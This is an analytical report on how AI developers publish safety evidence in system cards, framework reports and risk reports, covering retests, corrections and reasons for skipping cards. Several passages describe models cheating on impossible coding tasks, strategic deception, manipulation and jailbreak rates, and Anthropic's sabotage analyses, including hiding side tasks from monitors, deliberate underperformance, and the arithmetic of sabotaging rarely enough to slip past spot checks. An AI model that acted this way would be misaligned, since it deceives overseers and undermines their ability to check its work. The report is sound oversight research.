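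Sometimes the developer replaces the whole test. OpenAI tested GPT-5.1 by inserting known jailbreaks into harmful requests. By August 2026, it was using attackers that adapt over several turns, and it described those results as "directional rather than definitive". Because the tests differ, readers can't tell from the two documents whether OpenAI's models became harder to jailbreak in the nine months between them.

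Retesting the old model is still right, because both models are then tested the same way. Anthropic similarly advises readers to use its simulated conversations to compare models and to ignore the absolute scores. A developer could print the old model's originally published score beside its retest score and explain any difference.

### Corrections in a different document

Retesting can also expose mistakes in the parent card. One of Anthropic's tests gives a model impossible programming tasks and an instruction not to cheat, then measures how often it cheats anyway. A footnote in the Opus 4.1 addendum corrects two of the Claude 4 card's results on this test.

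| Model | Cheating rate in the original Claude 4 card | Rate in the Opus 4.1 addendum |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 5% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | (not yet released) | 18% |

The correction reverses the order of the two older models. In the original card, Opus 4 cheated half as often as Sonnet 4, but the corrected rate is more than twice as high. The original 5 percent for Opus 4 would also have made Opus 4.1, at 18 percent, look much worse, when the two models were about the same.

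Another footnote corrects the Claude 4 card, which had incorrect scores for two of the five criteria in a biology test. The test measures whether a model can design DNA that gets past screening by companies that make DNA to order.

Anthropic published the addendum on 5 August 2025 but didn't fix the figures in the Claude 4 card until 2 September. For those four weeks, people who consulted the card for Opus 4 or Sonnet 4 found the wrong numbers and had little reason to look for a correction in the footnotes of a document about another model.

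OpenAI handled a correction better in October 2026. Infobae reports that on the day the Rosalind addendum came out, the company lowered one of Astra's biology scores from 61.6 to 59.2 percent. The outside tester, SecureBio, had let Astra search the web during the test but had not let the comparison models do so. OpenAI made the change in the Astra card itself, where anyone checking that score would look for it.

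## Separate safety-framework reports and risk reports

Evidence on severe risks can be hard to find because Google, Anthropic and Meta publish much of it outside their model and system cards, partly to save space. The eight-page card for Gemini 3 Pro covers the severe-risk results in one page, whereas Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) runs to 25 pages. Google DeepMind says on its framework web page that the reports contain the full results and the cards summarize them.

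Anthropic also publishes risk reports separately because the risk that a model will sabotage the organisation using it depends on monitoring, security and access as well as on the model, and the same safeguards often cover many models. Its *Risk Report* (2026) therefore assesses all the company's models and safeguards together, including models that only its own staff use.

### Test results and risk arguments

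Suppose a model is good at finding flaws in software. In a framework report, the developer gives the test results and says whether the model has crossed the threshold. In a risk report, the developer must also consider who can use the model, what the monitoring might miss and how much damage an attack could do, and then defend a judgement about the remaining risk. A good risk report includes evidence against that judgement. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power call this kind of argument a safety case.

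The two kinds of report overlap. In September 2025, Google revised its framework to look more directly at the extra harm a model could be expected to cause, and estimating that harm takes some argument. But the Gemini 3 Pro report gives little evidence on whether the safeguards work. Google writes that its protections against cyberattacks substantially reduce the risk and that red teams continually test its safeguards, but it gives no results from those tests.

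### Cyberattacks in the Gemini 3 Pro card and report

The Gemini 3 Pro report repeats the results table from the model card word for word. On cyberattacks, the table shows that the model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set and none of 13 in a newer one, and that it met the alert threshold but not the critical level. Further detail is only in the rest of the report.

| Question about cyberattacks | Card | Framework report |
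|---|---|---|
| What is the critical level? | A name, "Uplift Level 1" | Enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale |
| What attacks does Google have in mind? | No answer | More than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years, with experts' estimates of what each phase cost |
| What do the challenges involve? | No description | Single tasks in the older set, such as exploiting a known flaw; complete attacks with several stages in the newer one |
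| How many attempts did the model get? | No answer | 75 per challenge, with one success enough |
| How did earlier models do? | No answer | Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of the 12 hard challenges |
| Are there doubts about the score? | None mentioned | The model used an unintended shortcut in 2 of its 11 solutions |
| What did outside testers find? | No answer | The model was faster than people at some well-defined tasks but struggled with hard ones |

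A model with a 1 percent chance of solving a challenge on each attempt has about a 53 percent chance (1 − 0.99⁷⁵) of solving it at least once in 75 attempts. A "solved" challenge may therefore be one that the model usually fails. Allowing many attempts is a sensible way to test for danger, since an attacker can also keep trying, but a reader of the card could easily mistake 11 out of 12 for a measure of reliability.

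The detail also lets readers find problems in Google's account. Google writes that Gemini 3 Pro was allowed more attempts than earlier models, but the same appendix lists 100 attempts for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More attempts therefore can't explain why Gemini 3 Pro did better than 2.5 Pro. Better tools might explain part of the improvement, because only Gemini 3 Pro could search the web. Google also warns that the comparison isn't exact.

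The report's text doesn't specify how many challenges a model would have to solve to reach the critical level. Google's cybersecurity experts look at the results and decide. The report gives readers much more of the evidence than the card does, but they still can't work out what result would have changed the verdict.

### Findings that the card leaves out

Some of the least favorable findings about Gemini 3 Pro appear only in the report. Outside testers found that the model had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google's experts thought this could affect users in rare situations but was very unlikely to cause severe harm, because the model wasn't good enough at stealth or at understanding its situation. The model card includes the scores for those two abilities but not the finding about deception.

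On manipulation, the card reports no significant increase in the model's success at changing people's minds, based on a study of 610 people in which some talked to a chatbot and others read flashcards. But in a separate test, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when Google had only told it to help a user reach a decision.

Google also changed its standard for risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the alert threshold, and for a time Google couldn't rule out that it had reached the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on a set of biology questions and about as well on a virology test, but it stayed below the alert threshold in the revised framework. Google says the revised threshold better reflects real-world harm. That may be right, but someone who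 read only the model card would not know that the standard had changed.

Google ran its full set of weapons tests, its misalignment tests and all the outside tests on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro rather than the final one. It argues that the final version was not materially more capable, and it ran limited extra weapons tests on the final version as a precaution.

The card says that severe-risk tests in the model's Deep Think mode gave consistent results, but the report has no results for that mode.

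Google doesn't name the outside testers in the report or publish their findings in full. The blogger thezvi objected that he couldn't verify whether the testers were trustworthy, and suggested that known testers could at least confirm the basic facts when a model comes out.

### Which Gemini models have a report

In July 2026, Google DeepMind listed only one framework report, for Gemini 3 Pro. It listed none for Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the conclusions about weapons for two Flash models relied on Gemini 3.1 Pro's results. The main published evidence on weapons for Gemini 3.1 Pro and both Flash models was therefore in Gemini 3.1 Pro's nine-page model card.

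| Model | Where to look for fuller severe-risk results |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Its own 25-page report |
| Gemini 3 Flash, December 2025 | The Gemini 3 Pro report |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | Its own card |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash, May and July 2026 | The Gemini 3.1 Pro card for weapons, and their own cards for extra tests on cyberattacks |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, August 2026 | The Gemini 3.7 report |
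| Gemini 3.8 Flash, September 2026 | The documents for Gemini 3.7 Flash |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 | Its own 217-page report |

Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.7 report matters more to readers than its Gemini 3 Pro report did, because the model card that links to the Gemini 3.7 report gives no severe-risk scores.

The card also shows why Google needs to repeat its misalignment tests. Gemini 3.7 Flash was about as good at stealth as Gemini 3.1 Pro but better at situational awareness. Google had played down the finding about deception in Gemini 3 Pro on the grounds that the model was weak in both abilities, so that argument may not hold for later models.

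The categories have changed as well. Google tested Gemini 3 Pro against two critical levels for "instrumental reasoning", but the 3.7 Flash card uses a single tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* introduced tracked levels in its April 2026 version. The two verdicts on misalignment are therefore based on different standards.

The Gemini 4 Argon report is almost nine times as long as Gemini 3 Pro's, and its new title, *Safety & Security Report*, is close to the name of the model report in the EU's code of practice. Its purpose has probably changed too. Google could clear Gemini 3 Pro by showing that it was below every critical level. Thezvi reports that Google couldn't rule out some thresholds for Argon, and in that case Google's rule is to act as if the model may have reached them. The case for release then depends on whether the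 safeguards work, as it would in a risk report.

### Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage

Anthropic (2025) wrote its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for more capable models. The company had already concluded that Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold for automated AI research at which it expected to need such a report, so its compliance with its own policy didn't depend on the report's argument.

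Anthropic finalised the report on 26 October 2025, about five months after it released Claude Opus 4 in May, and considered evidence up to 20 August. The report also covers Opus 4.1, but not Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had already released when it finalised the report.

Anthropic concludes that there is a very low but "not completely negligible" risk that the model will, on its own, take misaligned actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. This excludes cases where people deliberately use the model to cause harm. Anthropic gives no probability because it didn't think it understood the possible routes to harm well enough to agree on one.

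The argument rests on three claims about Opus 4:

1. It is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that take more than tens of minutes of independent work.
2. It can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks during complex tasks, even when told to.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to another.

To support the first claim, Anthropic cites test results and everyday mistakes. Opus 4 sometimes got two-digit arithmetic wrong, called software functions that didn't exist and tried to receive payments into invented accounts. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the model was faking incompetence, partly because Claude models had become more reliable only gradually. To fake that pattern, a model would have had to become both highly reliable and good at hiding it in a single step.

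Anthropic ran three tests for the second claim. In one, SHADE-Arena, the model had to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. When Opus 4 reasoned at length, it could not avoid mentioning the side task. In another, Opus 4 had to do machine-learning research badly on purpose. It generally either revealed this often enough to be caught or did the research adequately.

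The remaining test measured whether a model could sabotage rarely enough to escape spot checks. Suppose a model takes 1,000 actions and a monitor checks a random 1 percent of them. If the model sabotages each action with probability 1 in 1,000, it has about a 63 percent chance of sabotaging at least one and only about a 1 percent chance of being caught. At a rate of 1 in 10, the chance of being caught rises to about 63 percent. A dangerous model would therefore need to keep its rate very low without coordinating across separate conversations. Opus 4 was extremely bad at this in the conditions most like real use.

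Anthropic gives several reasons for caution about these results. It wasn't confident that it had drawn out the model's full ability. Opus 4 was also somewhat competent at sabotage when monitored and unmonitored situations were obviously different. And training had probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in its written reasoning, which all three tests monitored in some form. This last point weakens the evidence considerably, and a short card with a verdict would probably omit it.

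The third claim relies heavily on an alignment audit, in which Anthropic looked for signs of harmful goals. The company acknowledges that Opus 4 may still do something clearly misaligned in rare, isolated cases.

Anthropic then goes through nine routes to catastrophe, including doing poor safety research on purpose, hiding backdoors in code, corrupting the training data of later models, escaping from the company's control and influencing decisions inside a government. For each, it considers how much reassurance comes from the model's limits, its apparent goals, the safeguards and anything specific to that route. Anthropic is least able to rule out the model leaking confidential information to harm the company, but it considers this route the furthest removed from a catastrophe.

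The safeguards include security monitoring, checks on proposed code changes, and automated monitoring of how staff use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic calls its monitoring and security "incomplete but nontrivial". It explains which routes depend on these safeguards, so a critic can ask what would happen if a particular one failed.

An internal team and METR reviewed the report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), dated 28 October, records that Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts. Anthropic removed text from the public version if it could help people misuse AI, or if it was commercially sensitive and of too little public benefit to justify publishing. Both reviewers saw all the removed text and could comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

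METR also received some evidence that wasn't in the report, including more detail on how training had affected the model's written reasoning. Readers have to trust METR on those points, but that is better than having to trust only Anthropic, particularly because METR published its review under its own name.

### The argument for Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's next sabotage report, the *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, came out on 10 February 2026, days after the model's system card. This one was more than an exercise, because Anthropic had promised to produce such reports. Anthropic explains in the system card that it made the promise so that compliance with its policy wouldn't depend on difficult and subjective judgements about what its models could do, like the one it had made about Opus 4.6.

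Anthropic reused many of the pilot report's headings in the sabotage chapter of its February 2026 Risk Report but changed the balance of the argument. The pilot began with the claim about limited ability, which comes last in the Risk Report. The Risk Report starts with what Anthropic expected based on earlier models and training, then moves to the alignment assessment and whether the model could have fooled it.

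| | Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Long tasks | Often makes clear errors on tasks that take more than tens of minutes | Highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a human specialist hours |
| Hiding sabotage | Can't do it reliably on complex tasks | Better at completing suspicious side tasks without alerting automated monitors |
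| Anthropic's verdict on sabotage risk | Very low, but not completely negligible | Very low but not negligible |

In the pilot, Anthropic warned that losing much of the reassurance from any one source could raise the risk substantially. By February, limited ability clearly provided less reassurance, but Anthropic's conclusion hardly changed. Anthropic had other evidence, including studies of the model's internal workings, and it didn't think the model was deceptive enough to invalidate the alignment assessment. But without a probability, readers can't tell whether the risk stayed the same or rose within that broad category.

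The Risk Report also lists eight main routes instead of the pilot's nine, with no separate heading for the route about leaks. Anthropic may have covered that route elsewhere, but it was the one Anthropic had been least able to rule out, so readers following the argument over time would want to know what happened to it.

METR (2026) published two reviews of the Opus 4.6 report, one of a version dated 11 February and one of a version it received on 3 March. It recommended the review of the February version and expected Anthropic to update the public report to resemble the March version. In its review of the February version, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR judged the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in some places. The two reviews show readers what an outside expert first thought, before the developer had responded.

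### Risk Reports for a whole company

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy introduced regular Risk Reports, which Anthropic expects to publish every three to six months. The first, from February 2026, has more than 100 pages and covers four severe risks.

| Risk | Main models considered | Anthropic's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | Claude Opus 4.6, with shorter sections on others | Very low but not negligible |
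| Automated research that greatly speeds up progress | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4 | Very low but not negligible |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Claude Opus 4.6 | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

The report includes Sonnet 4 because it was the most capable Claude model with only the weaker of two levels of protection. A less capable model can pose more risk than a more capable one if its safeguards are weaker, so it makes sense to assess the two together. There would be no obvious reason to discuss Sonnet 4 in a card for Opus 4.6.

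For each risk, Anthropic considers how much its systems add to the danger from other companies' systems, and how large the danger would be if every developer had similar models and practices. The answers can be very different. If ten companies sell equally dangerous models, withdrawing one model may make almost no difference, even though the ten together pose a serious risk. A company that reported only its own contribution could make each release look harmless while the total risk grew.

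Anthropic also argues that the benefits of its work outweigh the risks, partly because being a leading AI company lets it develop safety practices and inform the public. This argument goes well beyond what a framework report covers. It is harder to check than a test score because Anthropic has a strong interest in the conclusion and readers may disagree about how to value the benefits.

### Meta's report on Muse Spark

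Meta has also moved beyond the short card it published for Llama 4. A year later, it published a *Safety & Preparedness Report* for Muse Spark. The title suggests that the report covers both everyday safety and severe risks.

*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* examines Meta's report, system cards from OpenAI and Anthropic, and, for Google, both the Gemini 3 Pro card and the framework report. It judges these documents by whether an outsider can follow the steps from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the risk that remains. This test is useful because a company could replace a short card with a long report and still not explain how its results led to the decision to release.

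### Timing and coverage

A separate report gives a developer room for the kind of argument in Anthropic's pilot, and outside reviewers can criticise it without delaying the card. But customers may start using a model before anyone outside the company can check the reasoning.

| Model | Release and card | Full report | Signed outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 26 October 2025 | 28 October 2025 |
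| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | November 2025 | None in the report |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early February 2026 | 10 February 2026 | 12 March 2026 |

Google published its card and report in the same month, so a long delay between the two isn't inevitable. Anthropic cut its delay from about five months to several days. The outside review of Opus 4.6 still took another month, which is a long time when companies are already building products on the model. A developer could shorten that wait by giving reviewers a draft before launch, but the reviewers would then have to work with an unfinished model or incomplete evidence.

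Limited coverage of other models is harder to fix. The sabotage chapter of Anthropic's first Risk Report takes up about 45 pages, but only about three cover models other than Opus 4.6. Those pages discuss both a version of Opus 4.6 that refuses less often and Claude Gov, a version of Sonnet 4.5 for government use. In the chapter on automated research, the section on other models shares one page with four other headings, including the overall risk assessment. Someone who uses one of those other models learns that Anthropic considered it, but not much about why Anthropic thinks it is safe.

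Because risk reports come out every three to six months, new models can also be released between them. For example, Anthropic later decided not to write a separate risk report for Claude Opus 4.8. For Claude Opus 5.5, the argument behind the verdict on misalignment is in a risk report published the month before the model's release, so readers have to work out for themselves how much of it still applies.

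## The reasons developers give for a shorter document or none

Developers usually have a reason for publishing less about a release. Anthropic, for instance, didn't publish a separate risk report for Claude Opus 4.8 because it had already assessed a more capable model. Other common reasons are that the model isn't at the frontier, that the release is only a preview, that the developer publishes one full report per model family, or that an existing card covers the same underlying model. Any of these can be a good reason, but each depends on a claim about the new model that readers can't easily check, because the evidence would be in the unpublished document.

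### The model is not at the frontier

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. The company explained that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, beat it on many benchmarks (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

This makes sense for severe risks, since a dangerous ability should normally appear first in the strongest models. OpenAI did publish a card for o3 and o4-mini that month, reporting that its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that oversees the Preparedness Framework, judged both models below the High threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. If GPT-4.1 was weaker than o3 in all three areas, it was also below the threshold.

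However, OpenAI compared GPT-4.1 with o3 when it explained the missing system card and with GPT-4o when it promoted the model. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* reports a 21.4-point gain over GPT-4o on the coding test SWE-bench Verified. Businesses already using GPT-4o were the obvious customers, and they needed to know whether GPT-4.1 was as safe as the model they had.

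SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, compared GPT-4.1 with GPT-4o in a financial-advice chatbot. According to CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, it gave the chatbot 11 security rules and ran more than 1,000 simulated cases. With the same instructions, GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow deliberate misuse. Adding OpenAI's recommended wording to those instructions didn't solve the problem and sometimes made it worse. SplxAI got better results after spending four to five hours writing new instructions from scratch.

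SplxAI sells this kind of testing, and its test started with instructions that suited the older model, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4.1 is less safe in general. But many businesses would have switched models without changing their instructions, and a system card could have warned them.

When CyberScoop asked for a fuller explanation, OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the company's 2023 post on AI governance and its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which it had revised on 15 April. In the post, OpenAI said it would give priority in safety testing to models more powerful than the current industry frontier. The framework applies to any release that has "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" and whose risks OpenAI's existing safeguards don't already address. It covers every frontier model for outside use, but covers incremental updates and distilled models (models that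 learn from a larger model's outputs) only if their abilities have increased unexpectedly. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

A developer has to run some tests before it can conclude that the framework doesn't apply, because it can't know whether an increase is unexpectedly large without measuring it. OpenAI may have run such tests for GPT-4.1, but it published no results from them at launch. The framework also covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It therefore doesn't justify leaving out results on jailbreaks or factual errors.

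Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, accepted that people can disagree about whether fine-tuned models need testing. But he criticized OpenAI for backing away from an earlier commitment to test them without being clear about it.

A month later, on 14 May 2025, OpenAI published some results for GPT-4.1 on its new Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page of test scores for its models. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* quotes the company as calling these scores "a subset" of its safety results. At about the same time, OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT and replaced GPT-4o mini there with GPT-4.1 mini, including for free users.

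The table below compares the scores VentureBeat took from the Hub with the scores for three other models in OpenAI's February 2025 card for GPT-4.5. Higher is better for all scores.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harmful requests | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Harder harmful requests | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
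| StrongReject, an academic jailbreak test | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Obeying the system's instructions over the user's | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

OpenAI may have changed the tests between February and May, so the small differences mean little. The StrongReject result is more worrying. In the GPT-4.5 card, OpenAI scored models on this test against the most effective tenth of jailbreak techniques for each prompt. If it used the same method for the Hub, GPT-4.1 was considerably easier to jailbreak with those techniques than GPT-4o.

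The Hub can't fully replace a card. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* quotes OpenAI as saying that system cards describe safety at launch and the Hub adds later measurements, but GPT-4.1 had no launch record to add to. The scores that VentureBeat lists also don't cover biological weapons or hacking. According to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*, OpenAI's competitor Anthropic tested GPT-4.1 as part of an exchange between the two companies that covered jailbreaks, hallucinations, deception and conflicting instructions.

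OpenAI had treated GPT-4.5 very differently two months earlier, even though, as some commentators noticed, it had described that model in the same way. In an early version of the card, dated 27 February, OpenAI (2025) writes in a single sentence that "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model" and that it is the company's largest language model. Interconnects' newsletter article *GPT-4.5* reports that the updated card no longer had this line, and the introduction on the current web page, OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card*, doesn't have it either.

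Interconnects argues that GPT-4.5 was a frontier model because it was the largest model the public had ever been able to try. OpenAI was using "frontier" to refer to ability, and on most of its severe-risk tests GPT-4.5 did worse than o1, o3-mini and OpenAI's research agent, deep research. Both meanings are reasonable, and whether GPT-4.5 counts as a frontier model depends on which one is used.

OpenAI published a full card for GPT-4.5 even though it considered the model behind the frontier. The card includes results on everyday harms, jailbreaks, bias and severe risks. Given 12 attempts at each hacking challenge, the model completed 53 percent of those at high-school level, 16 percent at college level and 2 percent at professional level. OpenAI also found that the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and rated it as medium risk overall. METR and Apollo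 Research each ran their own tests.

To justify having no card for this reason, a developer should already have published an assessment of a model at least as strong in every area of severe risk. It should also publish the new model's results on everyday harms at launch. OpenAI arguably met the first condition with GPT-4.1 but met the second a month late.

### The release is a preview

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported on 9 April that one had yet to appear. Google had advertised the model as its most capable yet and as the leader on common benchmarks, so it couldn't plausibly have called it behind the frontier.

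| Date in 2025 | What happened | Safety document available |
|---|---|---|
| Late March | Google makes Gemini 2.5 Pro public | None |
| 2 April | A Google DeepMind spokesperson says that a safety report and model cards are "forthcoming" | None |
| 9 April | Fortune reports that Google has published no card | None |
| By 17 April | Google publishes a model card and promises a fuller technical report with the final version | A six-page card |
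| 17 June | Date of Google's report on the Gemini 2.5 family | A 70-page report, with about 20 pages on safety |

Google called the model a preview during these weeks. The strongest argument for delaying a detailed report is that a preview may soon change. A detailed report in March would have described a version that Google replaced within weeks.

But a version can harm people once they are using it, and many people could use this one. Kahn and Nolan note that Google offered it through two of its products and was making it widely available to US college students. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, suggested that the April card was thin either because Google hadn't finished its safety tests or because it had decided to hold back the results until all its users had the model.

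Google's statement of 2 April fits the second explanation better, because the spokesperson said the company had tested the model before release, including with "assurance evaluations". But Google's outside testers had access to a preview version from May, so at least some of the testing in the June report apparently took place after the public had been using Gemini 2.5 Pro for over a month.

The delay also raised the question of whether Google had broken its promises. At the White House in July 2023, it had agreed to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the state of the art at the time. The reports were to cover safety tests and significant limitations. Google made similar promises under a G7 code that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. It told Fortune that any suggestion it had reneged was "inaccurate". The passages that Nolan and Kahn quote make no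 exception for previews, but since they also set no deadline, Google could argue that a late report still fulfils them.

A preview can have a system card. OpenAI published one for GPT-4.5, a "research preview", on the day of release, and the limited preview of GPT-5.6 in 2026 had one too. But the company released deep research in early 2025 and published its system card weeks later.

A preview is a good reason for a short or provisional document if few people have access, they know that the model is unfinished, and the developer publishes the main safety results before giving many more people access. The Gemini 2.5 Pro preview doesn't seem to have been limited to a few people, and Google doesn't seem to have published the main safety results before expanding access.

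### The report comes once per family

Google's spokesperson also said the company would publish its more complete safety report "once per model family". Models in a family often share much of their design, data and training, so separate reports would repeat much of the same material. A single report can also compare the models.

Bankston worried that Google might stop publishing separate results for versions it had fine-tuned for work such as coding or cybersecurity. He objected that these can behave very differently from the original model, Kahn and Nolan report. Even a modest change can have side effects, such as the extra factual errors that came with OpenAI's October 2026 update to Luna.

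Google's later practice partly addresses Bankston's point. Google now publishes a short model card for each new version of Gemini, so a coding variant would probably get at least a few pages, though the conclusions about severe risk might be based on an evaluation of another model.

It is also unclear what Google counts as a family. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.7 each have a framework report, but Gemini 3.1 Pro doesn't, so readers can't predict from the rule which release will have the next report.

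OpenAI handled this better with GPT-5 in August 2025. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) came out on launch day and covers a group of models, from the fast gpt-5-main to the small gpt-5-thinking-nano. The main text focuses on the two most important models, and an appendix has results for others.

One report per model family is enough if the developer publishes it with the first model and tests the others on whatever is likely to differ. The Gemini 2.5 report met neither condition fully, because it came late and had little evidence on the Flash models.

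### The underlying model is the same

OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of several models to people willing to wait and pay for the best possible answer. The GPT-5 card describes the Pro version as gpt-5-thinking with "parallel test time compute", which means that the same model does more computation on each question, probably by following several lines of reasoning and then choosing or combining the results.

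| Pro version | How OpenAI documented its safety |
|---|---|
| o3-pro, 2025 | Referred readers to the o3 card |
| GPT-5 Pro setting, August 2025 | Used the results for gpt-5-thinking, but ran the biology tests on Pro as well |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | Published a card for GPT-5.4 Thinking only |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | Generally used the results for GPT-5.5, but tested Pro separately in certain cases |

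OpenAI's reason in the case of o3-pro was that it used the same underlying model as o3. The company released GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 5 March 2026. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes Thinking as OpenAI's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High capability in cybersecurity.

That month, two safety researchers criticised the lack of a card for Pro. They had found the problem by accident, when they spent $6,000 running a set of biology questions on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking. Pro did noticeably better, but they found no published safety results to compare this with. They argued that GPT-5.4 Pro was probably the best model in the world for several kinds of work relevant to catastrophic risk, including biological research, and that OpenAI had released it without publishing any safety tests. They still thought it highly unlikely that the model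 posed a catastrophic risk, mainly because of OpenAI's other safeguards.

The researchers later corrected their post after a reader pointed out OpenAI's statement about o3-pro. They had also missed a similar explanation in the GPT-5 card. They acknowledged that Pro versions were probably existing models with extra computation, and that others had raised the same issue before. The correction weakens their suggestion that OpenAI had released an unexamined new model, but not their complaint that the public had no safety results for GPT-5.4 Pro as customers would use it. They still recommended that a small independent team quickly test such releases.

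Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, had already made a related point about o3-pro. He argued that the term "system card" is meant to reflect that the model isn't all that matters, a point OpenAI had made in the GPT-4 card. He said that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because the results would be similar or because it was busy with other launches, it should just say so.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a model solves a difficult problem 20 percent of the time, and its Pro setting makes eight independent attempts. If the system can always recognise a correct answer, it succeeds about 83 percent of the time (1 − 0.8⁸). If it chooses an answer at random, its success rate stays at 20 percent. Most real systems are probably somewhere in between.

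The effect on refusals is harder to predict. If each of eight attempts has a 1 percent chance of producing a harmful answer and the system selects the most detailed reply, the rate could rise to 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 7.7 percent. If the system selects a refusal whenever any attempt produces one, harmful answers would almost disappear. Results for the ordinary model don't show which case is closer to the truth.

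OpenAI's methods partly deal with the first problem. For GPT-5's hacking challenges, it counted a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts worked, which is about as generous as a Pro setting that always picks the right answer. But SecureBio's biology scores in the same card are averages over ten runs, with no such allowance. OpenAI also says in its framework that it aims to test models with the "highest-capability tier of system settings", which seems to describe Pro.

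In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI calls the results for gpt-5-thinking "strong proxies" for Pro and says that it therefore didn't repeat its safety evaluations on Pro. It accepted that the proxy has limits and made an exception for biology, because gpt-5-thinking was already close to the High threshold and parallel computation can raise some scores. OpenAI treated the model as High with and without parallel computation, so the additional results didn't determine the level of protection.

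OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) turns this exception into a more general rule. The company tests Pro separately when it thinks the setting could materially affect the risk or the safeguards the model needs. This is sensible, and it also makes it harder to justify skipping those tests without saying why. If OpenAI decided that GPT-5.4 Pro needed no separate tests, a sentence explaining the decision would have answered much of the March criticism.

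An existing card is therefore a good substitute when the model is well below the relevant thresholds, or when the original tests already allowed for many attempts. The developer should also have some evidence that refusals and other safeguards work equally well in the new setting.

### A more capable model already has an assessment

Google relied on the Gemini 3 Pro framework report for Gemini 3 Flash in December 2025, and Anthropic relied on its risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview for Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026. Each developer considered its new model less capable than the one it had already assessed. Anthropic's rule for Claude Opus 4.1 was similar, but it allowed for small gains in ability.

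For dangerous abilities, the argument can be written as an inequality. Let *T* be a capability threshold, *a* the ability of the model that the developer tested and *b* the ability of the new one. Then

if *b* ≤ *a* and *a* < *T*, it follows that *b* < *T*.

This argument is strong when both conditions hold. If the tested model is above the threshold, its result doesn't show whether the new model is above it too, though the developer can apply the same safeguards to both as a precaution.

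The first condition has to hold for the particular ability, and general benchmarks don't always show whether it does. OpenAI found an exception when it tested GPT-5 in simulated computer networks. Given 30 tries at each of five attack scenarios without hints, gpt-5-thinking solved none, while the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini solved one scenario twice. With hints, the smaller model was also the first to complete a harder scenario, an attack on an online shop. OpenAI thinks the larger model probably did worse because its attempts were typically shorter. OpenAI judged that neither model reached the High threshold, but it would have missed the smaller model's better results if it had assumed that model was weaker at everything.

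The argument works much less well for propensities (what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do), because a stronger model may behave better or worse than a weaker one. A model that is worse at biology can also be worse at refusing to help with it. GPT-4.5 was behind o1 on most severe-risk tests and also scored lower on StrongReject, at 0.34 compared with 0.87. It accepted 31 percent of harmless requests that included images, while o1 accepted 96 percent. However, Apollo Research found less evidence of scheming, which means pursuing a goal by deceptive or underhand methods, in GPT-4.5 than in o1.

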